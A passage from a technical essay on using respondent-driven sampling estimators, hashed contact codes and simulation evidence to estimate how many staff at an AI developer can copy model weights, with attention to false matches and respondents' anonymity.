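n3 = Σ [(*aₛ* − 1)/*h* × *Oₛ* × *Rₛ*] / Σ *Xₛ*

where both sums run over the seeds. Each term in the top line is the n2 calculation with one chain as the source of the reports and all the other chains as the sample to be hit.

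If the five chains in the example have 12 people each, every chain has 122 free ends and 48 respondents outside it. The numerator is 5 × 11/9 × 48 × 122, or about 35,787. Without teams, 160 of the 200 matches should be between chains, because four fifths of the sample is outside any given chain. Dividing the numerator by 160 gives an n3 of 224, the same as n2. If teams add 200 matches within chains and leave the 160 between chains unchanged, n2 drops to 112 while n3 stays at 224.

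That is the favourable case. People have a limited number of contacts, so someone with more of them in their own team has fewer elsewhere. In the example without teams, 40 of the 610 free ends stay within a chain and 570 leave it. Of those 570, 160 (28%) reach another chain. Suppose that team ties raise the total to 400 matches and the 28% share stays the same. Then about 318 ends stay inside and 292 leave, so only about 82 are cross-seed matches, and n3 comes to about 436. The true number is still 224, so n2 is half of it and n3 is nearly double. If two seeds' chains enter the same team, the error in n3 goes the other way, because the extra matches between that team's members then count towards n3.

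The estimator also discards matches within a chain. With *D* chains of equal size, it keeps 1 − 1/*D* of the matches, which is 80% for five seeds but only half for two. It keeps fewer when the chains are unequal. If one chain dominated as much as in the Moscow study by Wirtz and colleagues, it would contain 44 of the 60 respondents here, and the other four chains would contain four each. Only about 89 of the 200 matches would then be cross-seed, or roughly 45 distinct ties. Using more seeds preserves more matches but makes each chain shorter, so the sample depends more on whom the researchers happened to start with.

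### What the proofs establish

Khan and colleagues prove that all three estimators are consistent, by which they mean that the ratio of the estimate to the true size approaches one as the population and the sample grow together. The proof for n1 requires a random sample but no particular kind of network. The proofs for n2 and n3 require a configuration network, which is built by giving each person a number of ends drawn from a chosen degree distribution and then joining the ends in random pairs. They also require the number of respondents per seed to grow without limit and the number of matches per member of the population to approach a positive constant.

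Configuration networks have almost no teams. With the degrees in the example and 224 insiders, a person reached through a tie has on average 11 other ends, and the population has about 2,016 ends. The chance that two of someone's contacts know each other is therefore about 11 × 11/2,016, or 6%. In a ten-person team whose members all know each other, it is 100%. The theorem for n3 covers the same networks as the one for n2, so it shows that ignoring matches within chains does no harm when there is no clustering. Simulations matter so much for n3 because the theorem doesn't show that ignoring these matches corrects for clustering.

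Consistency is also a weaker guarantee than it might seem. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2018) shows that an estimator's error in people can grow even while its percentage error shrinks. This happens with the Lincoln–Petersen formula when the samples are a fixed share of the population. If the population is 100 times larger, the formula typically misses by about ten times as many people but only a tenth of the percentage. A consistency theorem describes ever-larger populations, so it puts no limit on the error for a developer with a few hundred insiders, or a few thousand at most.

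When a large part of a small population takes part, the harmonic mean overcorrects, just as degree weights do for a proportion. Suppose all 200 insiders at a company respond, and 150 of them know six others while 50 know 18. Every free end is a match, so n1 is exactly 200. But the harmonic mean is 7.2, while the true average is nine, so n2 is 8/7.2 × 200, or 222, which is 11% too high.

### The assumptions among a developer's staff

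The proofs for n2 and n3 start from seeds chosen at random from the whole population, which is impossible without a list of its members. Long chains gradually remove the effect of starting with people who are easy to reach, and *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual requirement at six or more waves. A chain of 12 people in which everyone recruits two others ends by the third wave. Real chains are often shorter still. *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs* (Rudolph, Nance and colleagues, 2024) examined rural US surveys with 562 seeds in total, of which 45% recruited nobody and only 8% started a chain that lasted five waves.

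The population also has to be closed, meaning that its members stay the same throughout the survey and respondents agree on who they are. Reported colleagues without access add to the number of free ends but can never be matches, because the researchers would not accept them as respondents. If three of every 12 reported colleagues lack access, the estimate is about a third too high. Staff who lose access during the survey have a similar effect if others keep reporting them. The Moscow study took two and a half years, and many staff permissions at an AI developer would change in that time. A survey of weight access would have to ask about a fixed date and finish within weeks.

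Ties have to be mutual, so that the number of insiders a person can report matches the number who could report or recruit that person. Working together is mutual, but knowing that a colleague has access often isn't. An engineer may know that the administrator of the storage system can read the weights, while the administrator doesn't know what the engineer can read. If 40 insiders could report the administrator, who can report only ten, the harmonic mean gives the administrator a weight of 1/10 instead of 1/40. n2 and n3 don't allow for one-way ties, but some estimators of proportions do. According to *Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2025), one of these estimators does especially well when the sample is a small part of the population and the groups being compared have similar numbers of ties in each direction.

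Random recruitment is probably the assumption surveys break most often. People tend to give coupons to contacts who resemble them. Visokay and colleagues add that even official manuals give participants rules of thumb for choosing recruits, such as picking people who do not know each other. Either practice would distort a count. Recruiting close colleagues concentrates the sample in a few teams, which adds matches and lowers n2. Recruiting people who do not know each other removes matches and raises n2.

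Visokay and colleagues tested how much this matters for proportions by surveying garment workers in Bangladesh during the pandemic. Respondents gave the phone numbers of other workers in their call logs. In one group, the researchers then called the contacts whom respondents were most comfortable referring, and in the other they chose contacts from the list at random. They compared the results for men with a 2017 survey of 1,500 workers on six characteristics, such as age and marriage. With the better of two methods for calculating margins of error, the intervals contained the 2017 figure for five characteristics when contacts were chosen at random, and for four when respondents chose them. With the standard method, the intervals contained it for one characteristic when contacts were chosen at random, and for none when respondents chose them. Choosing at random therefore helped a little,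 although the workforce may have changed since 2017. It also required respondents to hand over lists of their contacts, which insiders at an AI company would have good reason to refuse. Visokay and colleagues recommend random selection only for groups with little to hide.

Degrees have to be accurate, but an estimate of population size, like an estimate of a proportion, hardly changes if everyone forgets the same random share of their contacts, because free ends and matches fall together. Taking free ends from one question and matches from another is a greater risk, so both should come from the same list of contacts. The men in Bangladesh first said how many garment workers they spoke to by phone, and those who shared contacts then gave phone numbers for 74% of them on average. A survey that took its free ends from the first answer and its matches from the list would find only 74% of the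 matches it should, and would overestimate the population by about 35%.

Finally, the network has to be connected, so that a chain of acquaintances links every insider to every other. Insiders at a cloud provider might know hardly anyone at the developer. If all the seeds work for the developer, the survey counts only the developer's people. Even with seeds in both firms, the estimate is too low if respondents are not split in proportion to the firms' sizes. With 150 insiders at one firm and 50 at the other, no ties between them and 30 similar respondents from each, n2 comes to about 150 instead of 200, because the smaller firm is over-sampled and produces too many matches. With only one seed in each firm, there can be no cross-seed matches, and n3 gives no estimate. Visokay and colleagues left women out of their analysis because the network among women was too disconnected.

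Many published surveys don't report enough for readers to check these conditions, according to *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*. A developer's management could check some of them using an organisation chart, but outsiders would mostly have to guess.

### Population size and the number of matches

Precision depends on the number of distinct matched ties, which falls as the population grows. The table applies the n2 formula to populations of different sizes, using the degrees from the example. It assumes independent ties, so the errors are best-case values.

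| Insiders | Matched ties expected from 60 respondents | Typical sampling error | Respondents needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 100 | 10% | 60 |
| 500 | 45 | 15% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 21% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 7 or 8 | 37% | 220 |

The required sample grows with the square root of the population, so estimating a population of 3,000 takes fewer than four times as many respondents as estimating one of 224. The method would therefore be practical even for the higher of the two figures Habryka discussed for Anthropic, if enough people were willing to take part. A group of 30 insiders who all know each other needs no estimator, because any one of them could count the others.

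When there are no matches, all three formulas divide by zero and give no estimate. This is unlikely with 60 respondents, but if only 20 people from five seeds took part in a survey of 3,000 insiders, the expected number of matched ties would be about 0.9, and the chance of finding none would be about 42%. In simulations with samples of 250 from populations of 40,000, Khan and colleagues got no estimate from n1 in 3.9% of trials, from n2 in 6% and from n3 in 8.8%. With 500 or more respondents, the failure rates for n2 and n3 were below 0.1%.

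A survey that finds no matches still sets a rough lower limit on the population. If the expected number of matched ties were three, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. For the 60 respondents with 610 free ends, three matched ties (six matched ends) would be expected in a population of about 7,500, so a total well below that would be hard to reconcile with no matches. At an AI company, a more likely explanation than a population that large would be that respondents had left out colleagues who were taking part, or that the seeds came from groups with no ties between them.

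The standard way to avoid dividing by zero is Chapman's version of the Lincoln–Petersen formula, which Cheng and colleagues describe. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. With 60 respondents, 610 free ends and no matches, it gives 61 × 611 − 1, or 37,270. That number depends only on how many people the researchers interviewed and how many colleagues those people reported, so researchers should not treat it as an estimate of the number of insiders.

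## Replacing names with codes, and what the codes give away

To use any of the three estimators, researchers must know whether a reported colleague is also a respondent. Names would settle this, but few insiders would give researchers a list of colleagues who can copy the weights, so researchers can ask for codes instead. Each respondent gives a code for themselves and one for every insider they know, and a reported code that equals a respondent's code counts as a match. When more people share each code, the codes are harder to trace to individuals but produce more false matches.

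### Codes made from phone numbers

*Estimating the Size of the Methamphetamine-Using Population in New York City* (Dombrowski, Khan and colleagues, 2012) describes the "telefunken" code. It takes the last few digits of a phone number and records only whether each digit is odd or even, and whether it is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Each digit has four possible values, so three digits give 64 codes, four give 256 and six give 4,096. The ending 4827 becomes even-low, even-high, even-low, odd-high, and 53 other endings produce the same code. Respondents look up their contacts' numbers on their own phones, and the researchers never learn the digits.

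In New York, asking for more than three phone digits made respondents suspicious and raised questions from the ethics board, so the researchers added physical descriptions such as height and hair colour. *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men in Tbilisi* (Sulaberidze, Mirzazadeh and colleagues, 2016) and the protocol for *Project BESPOKE*, a survey of students in Nairobi, both combine descriptions with four digits and call the result an almost unique code for each person. Such codes help with matching but weaken anonymity. The New York descriptions alone took 128 different forms among 132 respondents, and a manager could probably recognise most staff from descriptions that specific.

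Khan and colleagues credit their co-author Ian Fellows with a more general design called Privatized Network Sampling (PNS). It takes an identifier that a person's contacts also know, such as the last six digits of a phone number, and puts it through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a random-looking string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, so matching still works, but there is no practical way to reverse the calculation. The software guide, *Privatized Network Sampling (PNS)*, recommends having more than ten times as many possible identifiers as people in the population, and ideally more than 100 times as many.

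*Estimating the size of hard to sample populations* (Tuyishime, Kayitesi and colleagues, 2025) uses PNS to count sex workers in Rwanda and describes the method's three estimators. The cross-sample estimator compares each person's reported contacts with the respondents in other chains, much as n3 does. The cross-alter estimator compares them with the contacts reported in other chains, so two respondents who know the same person produce a match even if that person never takes part. The cross-network estimator combines both kinds of match.

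The extra comparisons provide more data, but the estimators can disagree widely. At one Rwandan health centre, the cross-sample estimate was 104,226 and the cross-alter estimate was 27,472. Comparing reports with each other also works badly when the codes are short. The 610 free ends in the earlier example form about 186,000 pairs. With 256 codes, more than 700 of those pairs would match by chance.

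### False matches and how to correct for them

Suppose the company in that example, with 224 insiders and 60 respondents, uses four-digit telefunken codes. Of the 610 free ends, 200 are real matches and 410 point to insiders who did not take part. Each of those 410 has a chance of 1 − (255/256)⁶⁰, or 21%, of sharing a code with at least one respondent. That adds about 86 false matches, so the researchers see 286 matches instead of 200, and n2 falls from 224 to about 156.

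The simplest correction is to subtract the expected number of false matches. Dombrowski and colleagues calculated that about six of their 11 matches were false, which raised their estimate from 5,592 to 12,229. Khan and colleagues also subtracted false matches in their 2017 version of the method, but they noted that this can make the estimated population negative, for example when a survey produces ten matches and 12 false ones are expected.

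Their later version instead gives each match a probability of being real. Suppose that someone reports a code belonging to a respondent who knows *d* insiders. That respondent has about *d* − 1 free ends. If the population has *N* members and there are *C* codes, then on average (*N* − 1)/*C* other insiders share the code, each with about *h* ends, where *h* is the harmonic mean degree. If ties join ends at random, the report refers to the respondent with probability

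(*d* − 1) / [(*d* − 1) + *h* × (*N* − 1)/*C*]

With 224 insiders, 256 codes and a harmonic mean of nine, the other insiders who share a code together have 9 × 223/256, or about 7.8, ends. A match is real with probability 17/24.8, or 68%, if the respondent knows 18 insiders, and 5/12.8, or 39%, if the respondent knows six. Some codes belong to more than one respondent, so the 286 matching reports form about 342 report-respondent pairs. Summing the probabilities over these pairs correctly gives about 200 real matches.

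The formula contains *N*, the number the researchers want to find, so they solve it by trying different values. If they assume 156 insiders, the formula implies about 227 real matches, and putting that number into n2 gives 197, so 156 was too low. If they assume 300, n2 comes out at 253, so 300 was too high. If they assume 224, n2 also comes out at 224, so that is their estimate.

The derivation assumes that the sample is a small part of the population, but here it is 27% (60 out of an estimated 224). This assumption lets Khan and colleagues ignore that respondents who share a code have already used some of their ends in recruitment. Restoring the missing term changes the estimate from 224 to about 220, so omitting it makes little difference here. The correction also assumes that ties are random, and it doesn't account for the surplus of real matches within teams.

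The correction also cannot remove chance variation. The 410 free ends that point outside the sample refer to at most 164 people. If one of those people shares a respondent's code, every report of that person becomes a false match, so the number of false matches would typically differ from 86 by about 17. Subtracting 86 regardless would give estimates from 206 to 244, with ordinary sampling error adding further uncertainty. With 4,096 codes, the same calculation gives a range of about 218 to 229.

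Codes can also hide real matches, because two people must arrive at the same code for the same person. In Rwanda, some participants did not know their contacts' official names, which they needed for the initials in the code. The researchers advised them to start a mobile money transfer to the contact's number, which would display the registered name. Staff at an AI company may have separate work and personal phones, and may know colleagues only through a chat system. If mismatched codes hid 10% of the real matches, the estimate would rise from 224 to about 249.

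### Codes that some people share more than others

The calculations so far assume that every code is equally common. This is clearly untrue of physical descriptions and slightly untrue of telefunken codes. Three digits are low and even (0, 2 and 4) and three are high and odd (5, 7 and 9), but only two are low and odd (1 and 3) and two are high and even (6 and 8). Two random digits fall in the same category with probability 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3², or 26% instead of 25%. The difference compounds with each digit, so the 256 four-digit codes produce as many accidental matches as about 219 equally common codes would, and the 4,096 six-digit codes as many as about 3,240.

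Khan and colleagues offer a way to measure unevenness from the survey itself. If *x* people produce *y* different codes, the equivalent number of equally common codes is the *B* that solves

*y* = *B* × (1 − e^(−*x*/*B*))

One example is a code made from four age groups, three heights, three hair colours and five racial categories, which allows 180 combinations. If all 180 were equally common, 60 respondents would produce about 51 different codes. If they produced only 45, the code would distinguish people about as well as one with 100 equally common values. The PNS guide warns against relying on repeated codes in this way if anyone might have enrolled twice, because even one duplicate can cause a large error.

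### Simulations with 2,000 to 256,000 codes

Khan and colleagues tested the corrected estimators on simulated populations. The table gives their results for the coded version of n3, with 750 respondents from a population of 5,000 whose members knew ten others on average. The spread is the width of the range containing the middle half of the estimates.

| Number of codes | Median estimate (true size 5,000) | Spread |
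|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4,876 | 945 |
| 32,000 | 4,938 | 363 |
| 256,000 | 4,934 | 342 |

With 2,000 codes, the correction kept the median estimate within 3% of the true value, but individual estimates were much less reliable. Increasing the number of codes to 32,000 cut the spread of the estimates by more than half, and a further eightfold increase barely reduced it further.

Results were worse when people knew fewer others or the population was larger. In one set of trials with 500 respondents and an average of three contacts, the median for n2 was 4,705 with 2,000 codes and 4,901 with 256,000. In populations of 40,000, the same change in the number of codes moved the error in the median by 34 percentage points for n2 and 38 for n3. The share of trials that produced no estimate rose steeply with population size when there were 2,000 codes, but stayed low with 32,000 or more.

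The 2017 simulations by Khan and colleagues used the subtraction method and smaller code spaces of 100 to 4,000 codes. With 500 respondents, the coded estimates were 10% to 15% too high for populations of up to 12,500. In larger populations, the coded estimates varied so much that they were of little use, but estimates from uncoded data remained fairly accurate.

These populations are far larger than any plausible number of insiders, but the chance of an accidental match depends mainly on the number of codes per respondent. The good results in the table came with about 43 codes per respondent, or about 2,560 codes for a survey of 60 people. Six-digit telefunken codes would provide more than that. Four-digit codes would provide only about four per respondent, close to the worst row of the table. The company's estimate would still be less precise than the simulated ones, because 60 people produce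 far fewer matches than 750.

### The trade-off in a company of 3,000

An employer trying to identify someone from a code would search its whole staff, so privacy depends on how many employees share each code, counting those without access to the weights. The table assumes that there are 3,000 employees, including the 224 insiders, and that every code is equally common.

| Number of codes | Other employees with the same code, on average | Employees with a code to themselves | Expected false matches | n2 without correction |
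|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47 | 0% | 251 | 99 |
| 256 | 12 | 0% | 86 | 156 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 5% | 23 | 200 |
| 4,096 | 0.7 | 48% | 6 | 217 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 91% | 1 | 223 |

With 4,096 codes, the estimate hardly needs correcting, but about half the staff have a unique code. Following the PNS guide's advice for 224 insiders would mean using between 2,240 and 22,400 codes, which would give 26% to 87% of employees a unique code. The guide describes partial phone numbers as an added layer of protection, because an authority with the last five digits of a drug user's number could not easily find that person. This is reasonable for a city with eight million phones, where about 80 phones share each five-digit ending, but in a company of 3,000, about 97% of employees would have a unique ending.

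The much greater safety shown in the 256-code row depends on the employer knowing nothing except the code. If other answers show that the respondent works in a department of 250 people, on average only one other person there has the same code. An employer that already knew roughly who the 224 insiders were could narrow it down further, because about 42% of them would have a code that no other insider shared. For those insiders, it would learn who had taken part and which colleagues they had reported.

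### Reversing a code with a staff directory

A code is useful for matching only if colleagues can work it out from something they know about each other. The employer knows those things about everyone, so it can calculate the code for each of the 3,000 people in its directory and look up any code in the survey data.

Hashing does not prevent this, because the employer can hash each directory entry and compare the results with the codes without reversing the hash, which takes a computer less than a second. In Rwanda, Tuyishime and colleagues hashed two initials and five phone digits, deleted the original entries and described the codes as non-reversible. But there are only 26 × 26 × 100,000, or 67.6 million, possible combinations. An ordinary computer can calculate millions of hashes per second, so it could try them all within minutes, even without a directory, unless something secret was hashed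 with them.

The researchers can mix a secret key, a long random number, into every hash so that nobody without the key can calculate the codes. They then no longer need to make codes ambiguous and could use full work email addresses, which would almost eliminate false matches. The PNS guide's web page does the hashing on the respondent's own device, so no identifiers reach the server. But if the researchers put the key in that page, any respondent could read it and pass it to the employer. If they keep the key on their own server instead, respondents have to send them the names.

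Whoever holds the key can also reverse every code, so staff would have to trust the researchers and their computer security. A court could order the researchers to hand over the key and the data. Destroying the key and every copy of the names when fieldwork ends would remove that possibility, but the researchers would have to plan this in advance, since destroying evidence after an order arrives could be a crime. A court could still order them to hand over the key during the weeks of fieldwork, while it is in use.

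A cryptographic protocol can divide trust between two organisations, one with the key and one with the survey data. The respondent's device converts a colleague's email address into a number *g* and disguises it by raising it to a random power *r*. The organisation with the key raises the result to its secret power *k* and sends it back. The device then undoes the power *r*, leaving *g*ᵏ as the code. The key holder never sees the address, the device never receives the key, and the organisation that stores the codes cannot calculate new ones. To reverse the codes, someone would need the cooperation of both organisations, or a court order against each. The key holder would also have to limit requests, or a single participant could obtain codes for the entire directory.

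More elaborate protocols could avoid creating a readable table of codes. For n2, the researchers need only the number of respondents, their two mean degrees, and the numbers of free ends and matches. For n3, they need a few totals for each chain. Several organisations could hold encrypted pieces of the data and jointly calculate these totals without any of them seeing who reported whom. They should calculate them only once, at the end, because updating the totals after each interview would reveal how many matches the latest respondent had added.

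This would make errors harder to find. Tuyishime and colleagues checked their data for duplicate codes and for respondents who reported exactly the same contacts. A company survey that pays participants would need similar checks for people who enrol twice. The organisations would have to build every check into the protocol before they saw any data.

### Identifying people from their ties

Even if the codes stay perfectly secret, the survey data still show which coded people know each other. The employer can find a similar pattern in its organisation chart, calendars, chat records and software reviews. If someone in the survey data has 31 reported contacts in three separate groups, there may be only one employee who fits.

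Each identification makes the next one easier. As few as eight yes-or-no facts can single out one person among 224, if each fact splits the remaining candidates evenly, because 2⁸ is 256. If the employer has already identified ten insiders in the data, it can check which of them another respondent reported, and so learn ten such facts about that respondent. These facts will rarely split the candidates evenly, since people in the same team know many of the same colleagues, but knowing a respondent's team also helps to identify them.

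A participant who obtained the data would have an even better starting point, because they could recognise their own record from their answers. They could then identify their recruiter and the people they recruited, and keep following the ties from there. Removing interview dates and coupon numbers would slow this down. Deleting the individual ties once the totals were complete would stop it, but then nobody could check the estimate or try another estimator on the same data.

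### What recruitment reveals, and to whom

Some disclosures happen before the researchers receive any codes. Only people with weight access can take part, so anyone who hands a colleague a coupon reveals that they have it. The colleague may not have known, since people with access often know about someone else's access when that person doesn't know about theirs.

In the example, 55 of the 60 respondents joined through a colleague, so there would be at least 55 such disclosures. If every respondent received three coupons, up to 125 more might have gone to people who never took part. Any of those people could tell their manager about the approach. Inviting staff at random would avoid this, but the survey would no longer be a referral survey and would require a staff list.

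The finished data would also be valuable to a spy. The file would cover many more people than the 60 respondents, because they also report colleagues who didn't take part. If ties were random, they would report about 143 of the other 164 insiders, so the file would contain codes for roughly 200 of the 224. If each respondent could report only five contacts, as in the PNS guide's sample questionnaire, it would still contain codes for about 170. Both figures would be lower if ties were concentrated within teams.

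A spy who reversed the codes would have a list of most of the people able to copy the weights, and would know which colleagues could introduce them to each person. Outsiders could assemble much of the company's directory from professional networking sites and leaked phone records. The company already has to protect its access roster, and the survey would create a second, less complete one, held by an organisation that may have weaker security.

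Once employees were used to receiving coupons from genuine researchers, a spy could print similar coupons and run the same survey, asking for names instead of codes. The spy might then not need to steal the file.

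## How the estimators perform in simulation when people cluster in teams

The proofs for n2 and n3 cover only networks with almost no clustering, so the evidence on how they perform with teams comes from simulation. Researchers simulate many referral surveys on a network of known size and compare the estimates with the true number. Khan and colleagues did this for n3. The estimator was accurate on artificial networks and performed well on a real online network, but its estimates were far too low on artificial networks divided into communities when few ties crossed between them.

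### Accuracy without teams

Khan and colleagues used five families of artificial network. Three were configuration networks, in which the numbers of contacts followed a lognormal, Poisson or exponential distribution. The fourth was an Erdős–Rényi network, in which every pair of people is equally likely to know each other. The fifth was a Barabási–Albert network, in which newcomers tend to connect to people who already have many contacts, creating a few hubs. The populations had 5,000 to 40,000 members, with an average of three, five or ten contacts each. For each combination, the researchers built 30 networks and drew 30 samples of each size (250, 500 and 750 people) from every network.

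Each referral survey began with seven seeds chosen at random from the whole population. Each participant got three coupons and had a 90% chance of recruiting two randomly chosen contacts and a 10% chance of recruiting one. A new seed would join if recruitment stalled, but this would almost never happen because participants recruited 1.9 people on average.

The table shows the results for n3 with 750 respondents, an average of ten contacts and so many codes that false matches hardly mattered. The spread again covers the middle half of the estimates.

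| True population | Median n3 | Spread | Spread as a share of the true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,934 | 342 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 9,927 | 1,069 | 11% |
| 20,000 | 20,019 | 2,731 | 14% |
| 40,000 | 39,965 | 9,621 | 24% |

The medians are all within 1.5% of the true value. With 250 respondents instead of 750, the spread for the population of 5,000 tripled to 1,081, but the median stayed close, at 4,973. With 750 respondents and an average of three contacts, the median was 4% too low and the spread was 849.

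A developer's insiders would differ from these simulated populations in nearly every respect.

| Setting | Simulations | A survey of weight access |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 5,000 to 40,000 | Tens to a few thousand |
| Share of the population in the sample | 0.6% to 15% | 27% in the example of 60 respondents and 224 insiders |
| Seeds | Seven, chosen at random | Whoever the researchers can reach |
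| Recruits per participant | 1.9 | About 1.1 at the rate of coupon returns in Moscow |
| Choice of recruits | Random | Probably close colleagues |
| Chance that two of a person's contacts know each other | 0.2% in an Erdős–Rényi network of 5,000 with ten contacts each | 80% in a ten-person team where everyone also has one outside contact |

The larger share of the population would help, because more of the reported colleagues would be respondents. In the last row, which matters most, a team member has ten contacts. These contacts form 45 pairs, and 36 of those pairs are teammates who know each other.

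### A real network with random seeds

Khan and colleagues ran their simulated surveys on 51,406 members of Brightkite, a social network whose users shared their locations. They drew 900 samples for each combination of sample size and number of codes. On average, 17% of the pairs among a member's contacts were connected to each other.

On a real network with moderate clustering, the n2 estimates were too low at every sample size and with every number of codes. Adding respondents did little to reduce this bias, because the chains kept producing surplus matches. The n3 estimates, which count only cross-seed matches, showed no consistent bias, and larger samples brought their median closer to the true size and narrowed their range.

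The method worked partly because seven random seeds among 51,406 people are unlikely to be near one another. But in a company with 200 insiders in 20 teams of ten, there is a 39% chance that at least two of five random seeds are in the same team. Actual seeds would probably be even closer together, because researchers would find them through the same few introductions.

### All the seeds in one community

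Khan and colleagues tested what happens when seeds start close together. They divided a population of 10,000 into communities and placed all seven seeds in the first one. People had five contacts on average, and the sample size was 500. Each community began as a separate network. The program then went through the members and, with a set probability, replaced one of a member's ties with a tie to someone in another community.

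That probability differs from the share of ties that cross between communities. Each replacement removes two ties inside communities and adds two between them, so that everyone keeps the same number of contacts. With five contacts each, a probability of 0.1 means that about 8% of all ties are between communities, and 0.5 means about 40%.

| Communities | Probability of an outside tie | Ties between communities | Median n3 (true size 10,000) | Spread |
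|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 40% | 9,346 | 2,034 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 32% | 8,640 | 2,010 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 24% | 7,595 | 1,962 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 16% | 5,526 | 1,865 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 8% | 3,088 | 1,103 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 40% | 8,374 | 1,900 |

The number of communities mattered less than their isolation. At a probability of 0.5, the median was 9,978 with two communities and 9,798 with four, and with 16 it was only 16% too low. With eight communities and a probability of 0.1, it was 69% too low. (For a probability of 0.2, the paper's text gives the estimate as roughly 45% of the true size, but the 5,526 in its table is 55%, so 45% is presumably the shortfall.) These figures are for lognormal networks, and the other families gave similar results.

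n3 corrects for clustering only if different chains explore different parts of the network. Here they all began among the same 1,250 people, so they kept meeting one another there, and every meeting counted as a cross-seed match. The estimate of 3,088 is the size of about two and a half communities. Repeating the survey would not have exposed the error, since the middle half of the estimates covered a range of only about 1,100. A research team that used the same starting community each time would have kept getting about a third of the true number.

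In the ten-person team from the table above, 10% of each person's ties lead outside, which is close to the worst row of the community experiment. That comparison somewhat overstates the company's problem, because a community of 1,250 can contain an entire sample of 500, while recruiters in a team of ten soon run out of teammates and have to pass their coupons to people outside the team. The simulation is a better match for a developer whose insiders belong to two or three large departments than for one with many small teams. Khan and colleagues did not test small teams, or seeds spread over several communities.

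In a simulated population of 10,000 without communities, the seeds' popularity had little effect on the median estimate. The median stayed between 9,767 and 10,105 whether the simulation strongly favoured the best-connected people as seeds or the least connected. Researchers could therefore start with well-connected insiders, as long as they come from different parts of the company.

### Four sealed teams

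An extreme case shows the effect of seed placement most clearly. Suppose 200 insiders work in four teams of 50, and each knows all of their teammates but no other insiders. The n1 formula (respondents divided by the share of reported colleagues who also took part) is close enough here, even if we count each person as their own contact to keep the numbers round.

If the seeds are in two of the teams and 30 people respond in each, then 30 of every 50 reported colleagues are respondents. The estimate is 60/0.6 = 100, which is the combined size of the two teams the survey reached. If 15 people respond in each of the four teams, then 15 of every 50 reported colleagues are respondents, and the estimate is 60/0.3 = 200, which is correct.

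Reaching every team is not enough if some respond more than others. Suppose 30 respondents come from one team and ten from each of the other three. Half of the reports then have a 60% chance of being a match and half have a 20% chance, for an average of 40%, so the estimate is 60/0.4 = 150. For sealed teams of equal size, the general rule is

estimate = team size / Σ *pᵢ*²

where *pᵢ* is the share of respondents who come from team *i*. The sum is the chance that two respondents picked at random, with repeats allowed, belong to the same team. It is smallest, and the estimate largest, when the teams are equally represented.

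n3 does not solve this problem. With one seed in each of the four teams, there are no cross-seed matches, so it gives no estimate. Two seeds per team make it possible to calculate n3, but the result is wrong. With eight chains of eight respondents each, it comes to 324, because the formula ignores nearly half of the matches while leaving out only one eighth of the sample for each chain. Four chains of 15 respondents in only two of the teams give 139.

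Researchers who know each respondent's team can make a separate estimate for each team and add them up. In the uneven case, the estimate is 30/0.6 = 50 for the first team and 10/0.2 = 50 for each of the others, which gives the correct total of 200. This makes the survey somewhat less anonymous, because respondents must reveal their team.

Separate estimates still leave out any team without respondents. If the survey reaches only two teams, each respondent reports 49 colleagues, all in their own team. A company with only those two teams and 100 insiders would produce the same data, so no formula can distinguish the two companies.

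People usually know someone outside their team, but a few such ties barely change the estimate. Suppose every insider also knows one randomly chosen person in another team, and 30 people respond in each of two teams. They report 60 contacts outside their teams, about 40 of them in teams the survey never reached. If people don't list themselves as contacts, the estimate rises only from 101 without these ties to 103 with them. Asking which department each contact belongs to would make the 40 reports more useful, because researchers could then look for new seeds in the departments they had missed.

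Some real populations contain groups with no recorded ties between them. Project 90, a study in Colorado Springs, mapped social ties among sex workers, people who inject drugs and their partners. It recorded 5,493 people in 125 separate clusters, the largest with 4,430 members. *Population Size Estimation for Respondent-Driven Sampling and Capture-Recapture* (2022) simulated referral surveys in that largest cluster and found negligible bias in the size estimates. Even a perfect estimate for the cluster would miss the other 1,063 people, or 19% of the total. Some of the clusters may actually be connected, because the map relied on reports from about 600 participants and could have missed ties.

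### How clustering widens the margin of error

Clustering also makes estimates less precise, even when the seeds are well placed. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. If the design effect is five, an estimate from 500 respondents is only as precise as one from 100 people chosen at random.

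*Respondent-driven sampling as Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Goel and Salganik, 2009) calculates how much clustering reduces the precision of a referral sample in a population with two equal groups. One coupon in ten crosses to the other group, so after five referrals the chain is still about twice as likely to be in the group where it started. With an infection rate of 10% in one group and 30% in the other, a single chain of 500 people estimates the overall rate as precisely as a random sample of 335. If participants instead recruit zero to three people each, as in a study in two Mexican cities, a sample of 500 is only as precise as a random sample of 136, because people who share a recent recruiter tend to come from the same group.

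Many small groups are no better than two large ones. Goel and Salganik prove that a population with many small groups of two types behaves exactly like one with two large groups, if the strength of the ties between groups is set to match. Bottlenecks can also do harm when they don't follow the characteristic that the survey measures. For example, a divide between two offices could make an estimate of the share of insiders who had read the weights in the past 90 days less reliable, if people in one office did so more often.

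Goel and Salganik (2010) then used real networks in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulating surveys of 500 people on the largest Project 90 cluster and on friendship networks from 84 American schools with a median size of 753 students. They assumed favorable conditions, with random recruitment, accurate reports and no refusals. The estimates of proportions had almost no bias, but the median design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11.0 in Project 90. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 62% of the time in the schools and 52% in Project 90.

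These design effects probably overstate the problem for a small company, because the simulations let people take part more than once. Without repeats, a sample of 500 from a school of 753 would cover two thirds of the students, and its estimates would vary much less.

The standard sampling weights overcorrect when so much of the population takes part. Gile's *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (2010) adjusts them by simulating recruitment without repeats, but the method requires the population size, which is the number a survey of access to model weights would be meant to estimate. Researchers could try several plausible sizes and see how much the results changed.

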